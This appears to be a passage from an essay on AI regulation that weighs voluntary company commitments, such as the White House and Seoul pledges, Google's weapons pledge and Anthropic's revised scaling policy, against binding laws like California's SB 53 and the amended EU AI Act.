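Gregory Dickinson (2026) distrusts new statutes much more. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate badly. He says legislators can't foresee how the technology will develop, and large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He gives the example of Bluesky, a small network that left Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify their users' ages. He would rather rely on general law, such as liability for injury, contract and the prohibition of fraud, and let judges adapt it case by case. He cites Calo's 2017 paper as an overview of policy debates.

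Dickinson and Calo both value general rules that courts can enforce, and neither defends soft law. Dickinson complains that cumbersome procedures push agencies away from formal rules and toward guidance documents, which are less transparent and harder for the public to challenge. The driverless-car slideshow that the Mercatus commentary approved of looks like an example of the guidance he dislikes.

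Dickinson's position is weakened by the gaps in general law and by the fact that courts usually act after someone has been hurt and knows it. Title VII is general enough to fit his argument, but Congress had to pass it. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that about 88 percent of the regulatory gaps AI creates in the United States needed only clarification or amendment of existing law, and about 12 percent needed new laws. These figures support Dickinson over anyone who wants a new code for everything, but amending a statute still requires a legislature to act. They fit Calo's piecemeal approach best.

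In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) thinks governments should begin with a national registry of the most advanced models, rather than with a debate about which rules to adopt, because they know little about these models beyond what companies choose to disclose. She first proposed the registry with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would have to tell the government, confidentially, how large each model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any safety standard, but they would face penalties for false or incomplete disclosure. Business customers would also face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

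This is hard law that contains very little about how AI should behave. It suits a government that doesn't yet know which rules it needs, but is useful only if officials act on what they learn. The power to suspend a model would also need limits, since an official with no standard to apply could use it too readily or never.

Hadfield's plan keeps a role for private bodies in writing the detailed rules. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, object that industry standards let people whom voters can't hold to account make value judgments, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for innovation. They would have government set the outcome, for instance hiring without unjustified disparities, and license private regulators that compete to achieve it. Companies would have to hire one. This preserves the expertise and flexibility that Marchant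 valued but makes participation mandatory. Companies would look for the most lenient regulator, so the plan's success depends heavily on how strictly the government audits the regulators.

Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, takes a similar view. He and Christoph Winter want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they hire experts, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report information. He concedes that a libertarian may doubt that a government with this added capacity would refrain from regulating unnecessarily.

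Expertise doesn't by itself give an institution authority, though. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these governments relied mostly on institutions that existed before they took on AI duties, and that only nine of the 144 bodies it recorded were dedicated AI regulators. Only six provisions on evaluating general-purpose models were in binding law, and two of those set up an institution without requiring any evaluations. The institutes could measure and advise, but their findings would have no consequences for a company unless their mandates changed.

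## Voluntary promises and binding AI laws, 2023 to 2026

Most of the principles Calo criticized were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had broken them. In 2023 the largest AI companies began making more specific voluntary commitments. These allow a fairer test of his criticism, because one can ask whether a company kept its promise, whether it could drop it on its own, and whether the promise delayed a law or led to one.

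### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House about their generative AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

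In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 phrases from the commitments. A company earned one point for a phrase only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and phrase. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy".

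The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, Anthropic second with 80, and Apple last with 13. Scores were worst on protecting model weights, where eleven companies got nothing. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure must be the right one: with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21 percent.)

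A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose security details that could help attackers. High scores can also be misleading. The average for labeling was 92 percent, but many companies got full marks because they had no sound or image models to label. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

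Every company published what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, and eight companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Calo's argument about incentives would predict roughly this pattern, though what companies disclose may not match what they do. The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed companies' behavior. OpenAI, for example, might have red-teamed its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders could judge its effect.

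Any of the 16 companies could have withdrawn without a penalty, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. But the promises did not keep the Biden administration from issuing a binding executive order on AI three months after the first seven companies signed. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, while nobody undid the commitments. It is harder to know whether the promises took pressure off Congress.

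### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to say what level of risk from its most advanced models it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This condition for stopping made the commitments more demanding than most of the White House text, though each company chose its own limit.

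At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access. When the magazine asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, the technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

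That reply is close to what Calo complained about, because an official who was asked about binding rules pointed to voluntary ones. It doesn't show that Britain would have legislated without the voluntary ones. Yoshua Bengio, who wrote a scientific report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the commitments but told the press that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor (2024) reported. More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

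### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven. The pledge, as worded in Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update*, ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, along with surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google cautioned on the same page that "this list may evolve".

On February 4, 2025, Google removed both items. Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the new principles, gives the company's reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology, countries were competing to lead in it, and Google believed democracies should lead. Google therefore wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post does not mention the weapons pledge. Fortune (2025) reported that when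 the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the post.

Google now promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The old principles ruled out weapons and applied a similar test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, so in effect Google now weighs up weapons work instead of ruling it out. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether Google has broken this promise than whether it had broken a ban on weapons, because Google does the weighing. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, calls the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

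Google's pledge lasted more than six years, and giving up the Maven contract was a real sacrifice. But Google could end the pledge without anyone's permission. The pledge probably didn't delay a law, because governments that buy weapons have their own reasons not to restrict them. Even the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a critic who wants statutes instead of pledges would need a different statute to cover those systems.

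### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

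Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had become hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. It cited the research institute RAND, which considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

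Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

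The original promise affected Anthropic's conduct. To comply with it, the company built filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is clearly more than the almost nonexistent effect Hagendorff attributed to ethical codes. But Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

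Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Calo makes a similar point about market incentives, but here a company was making it about itself. The argument also suits a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was Anthropic's real reason or an excuse.

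Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop models whose risks the company can't keep within its own limits. It isn't obvious how the new policy fits with that promise, and no court or agency is responsible for deciding.

### Laws built on company policies

Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a success that counts against Calo's criticism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the RSP's first version, and governments later began to require such policies. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, agrees that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in all three places.

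SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Voluntary promises led to this statute, at least in part, as defenders of soft law say they can.

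But California's SB 53 requires developers to have a framework and lets them decide most of its content. A developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, and the law doesn't require anyone to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for its legal duties, so its promise to pause was in a document it could still change freely. The law makes it risky to lie about a framework, but it wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping the promise.

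The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a firmer legal basis. The AI Act imposes duties on their developers, and the code, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet them. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it gains little by refusing because it must still comply with the Act and show how. Calo's objection to principles as a substitute for law hardly applies here, but Hadfield and Clark's worry about who makes value judgments does, since the people who draft a code partly decide what the law will mean in practice.

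### Delays and additions in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including screening job applicants and credit scoring. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep automatic logs and provide for human oversight. According to a table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, came into force on July 27, 2026, and moved that date to December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

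A company that sells hiring software in Europe therefore has another sixteen months to meet these requirements. A rejected applicant can still rely on ordinary anti-discrimination law, but will find it harder to learn what the software did if the company kept no logs.

The law firm Lewis Silkin writes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the omnibus aims to simplify the Act, reduce its burden and address acknowledged difficulties in implementing it. These aims respond to complaints about the law itself, which legislators could have acted on even if no company had ever published AI principles. Soft law is evidently only one of the things that can delay binding rules.

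Weakening a law takes more effort than weakening a promise. The European Commission proposed the wider package on November 19, 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the European Parliament and the member states had to agree before anything changed. That took eight months and ended with a new fixed date, whereas Google dropped its weapons pledge by publishing a blog post. Still, companies that had put off their preparations in the hope of a delay did get one.

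The same amendment made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

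On the same day, providers of older generative AI systems had to begin marking their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, as providers of new systems already had to. Companies had promised the White House something similar in 2023, and in Europe providers that don't comply now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. The White House promises can't fully explain the European rule, since the Commission had proposed disclosure rules for deepfakes in 2021.

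### Preemption and Calo's later views

In the United States, states such as California have passed most of the new AI rules, and some federal politicians want federal law to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

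Calo opposed the campaign in a UW News interview, *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026). He said that, as of that March, Congress had considered preemption and declined, and that the president had no power to tell states how to legislate. He also thought the case for preemption was mistaken, because there was "almost nothing standing in the way of AI innovation" in terms of regulation. He said Colorado and Texas had laws with "a kind of European flavor of risk management", while other states dealt with particular problems such as deepfakes. He wanted states to try different laws so everyone could learn from the results. Defenders of soft law recommend voluntary codes for much the same purpose, but a state can punish a company for ignoring a statute.

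Calo had been less enthusiastic about state legislation two years earlier. On July 11, 2024, he asked the Senate Commerce Committee for a comprehensive federal privacy law. In his *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2024), he called it "unrealistic and wasteful" to expect technology companies to follow a patchwork of state laws. Senator Roger Wicker asked whether letting states go further would recreate the patchwork. Calo answered that in a perfect world, federal law would set a minimum and states could add to it, but companies would find it very difficult to run global systems differently in each state (Miller 2024, *Transcript*). The committee's chair understood him to mean that federal preemption was necessary.

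The two positions are compatible if preemption is acceptable only when Congress replaces the state laws with a strong federal one. In 2024 Calo asked for such a law, and in 2026 he objected to removing the few rules that existed. But he hasn't explained why a patchwork of state laws that is wasteful for privacy would be useful for AI, when the same companies have to comply with both.

The testimony applies the essay's preference for rules to privacy, though it doesn't discuss AI principles. Calo wanted the law to limit how much data companies may collect and to treat sensitive facts that AI infers about people like sensitive facts that they disclose. He told the senators that consumers could not protect themselves by choice alone. People choose how much fat they want in their milk, he said, but there are also limits on arsenic.

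In his written answers, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, he recommended penalties for harmful uses such as political deepfakes and non-consensual pornography, and said Congress should expect adequate safeguards from companies that offer generative AI to the public. He supported the Take It Down Act, a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, but suggested replacing its 48-hour removal deadline with a "reasonable" one. Congress passed the bill in 2025. The law applies to people who publish the images and platforms that host them, while the EU's new ban also covers the software that makes them.

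In *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, published in late 2025, Calo disputes the main reason that Marchant and others had given for soft law, the pacing problem. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, explains that Calo regards this problem as part of a "myth" that new technology is ungovernable. Calo thinks legislators wrongly treat technology as something that simply arrives and leaves them to adapt. He proposes that lawyers first define a technology, then work out how it affects people, then state what goal the law should serve, and only then choose an intervention.

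One of Calo's own examples shows how legislators can move too fast. In the interview *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), he describes how Nevada wrote an early driverless-car law around Google's car. The definition was so broad that it also covered luxury cars with features such as self-parking, and Nevada had to repeal the law within a year and start over. Calo concludes that legislators need better advice, though Marchant could use the same story to argue for guidelines. Calo wants far more work like that of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until lawmakers defunded it in 1995. He also still wants legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

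Wu accepts much of this but thinks the pacing problem is real, and points to the EU's difficulty fitting systems like ChatGPT into the AI Act. The EU legislated anyway, so Wu concludes that the problem is no excuse for doing nothing. Wu also objects that Calo considers only whether government intervenes and leaves out the rules that people outside government make. Some of the earliest organized attempts to regulate AI-generated content online came from volunteer moderators on Reddit, who can remove a post or ban a user without a statute.
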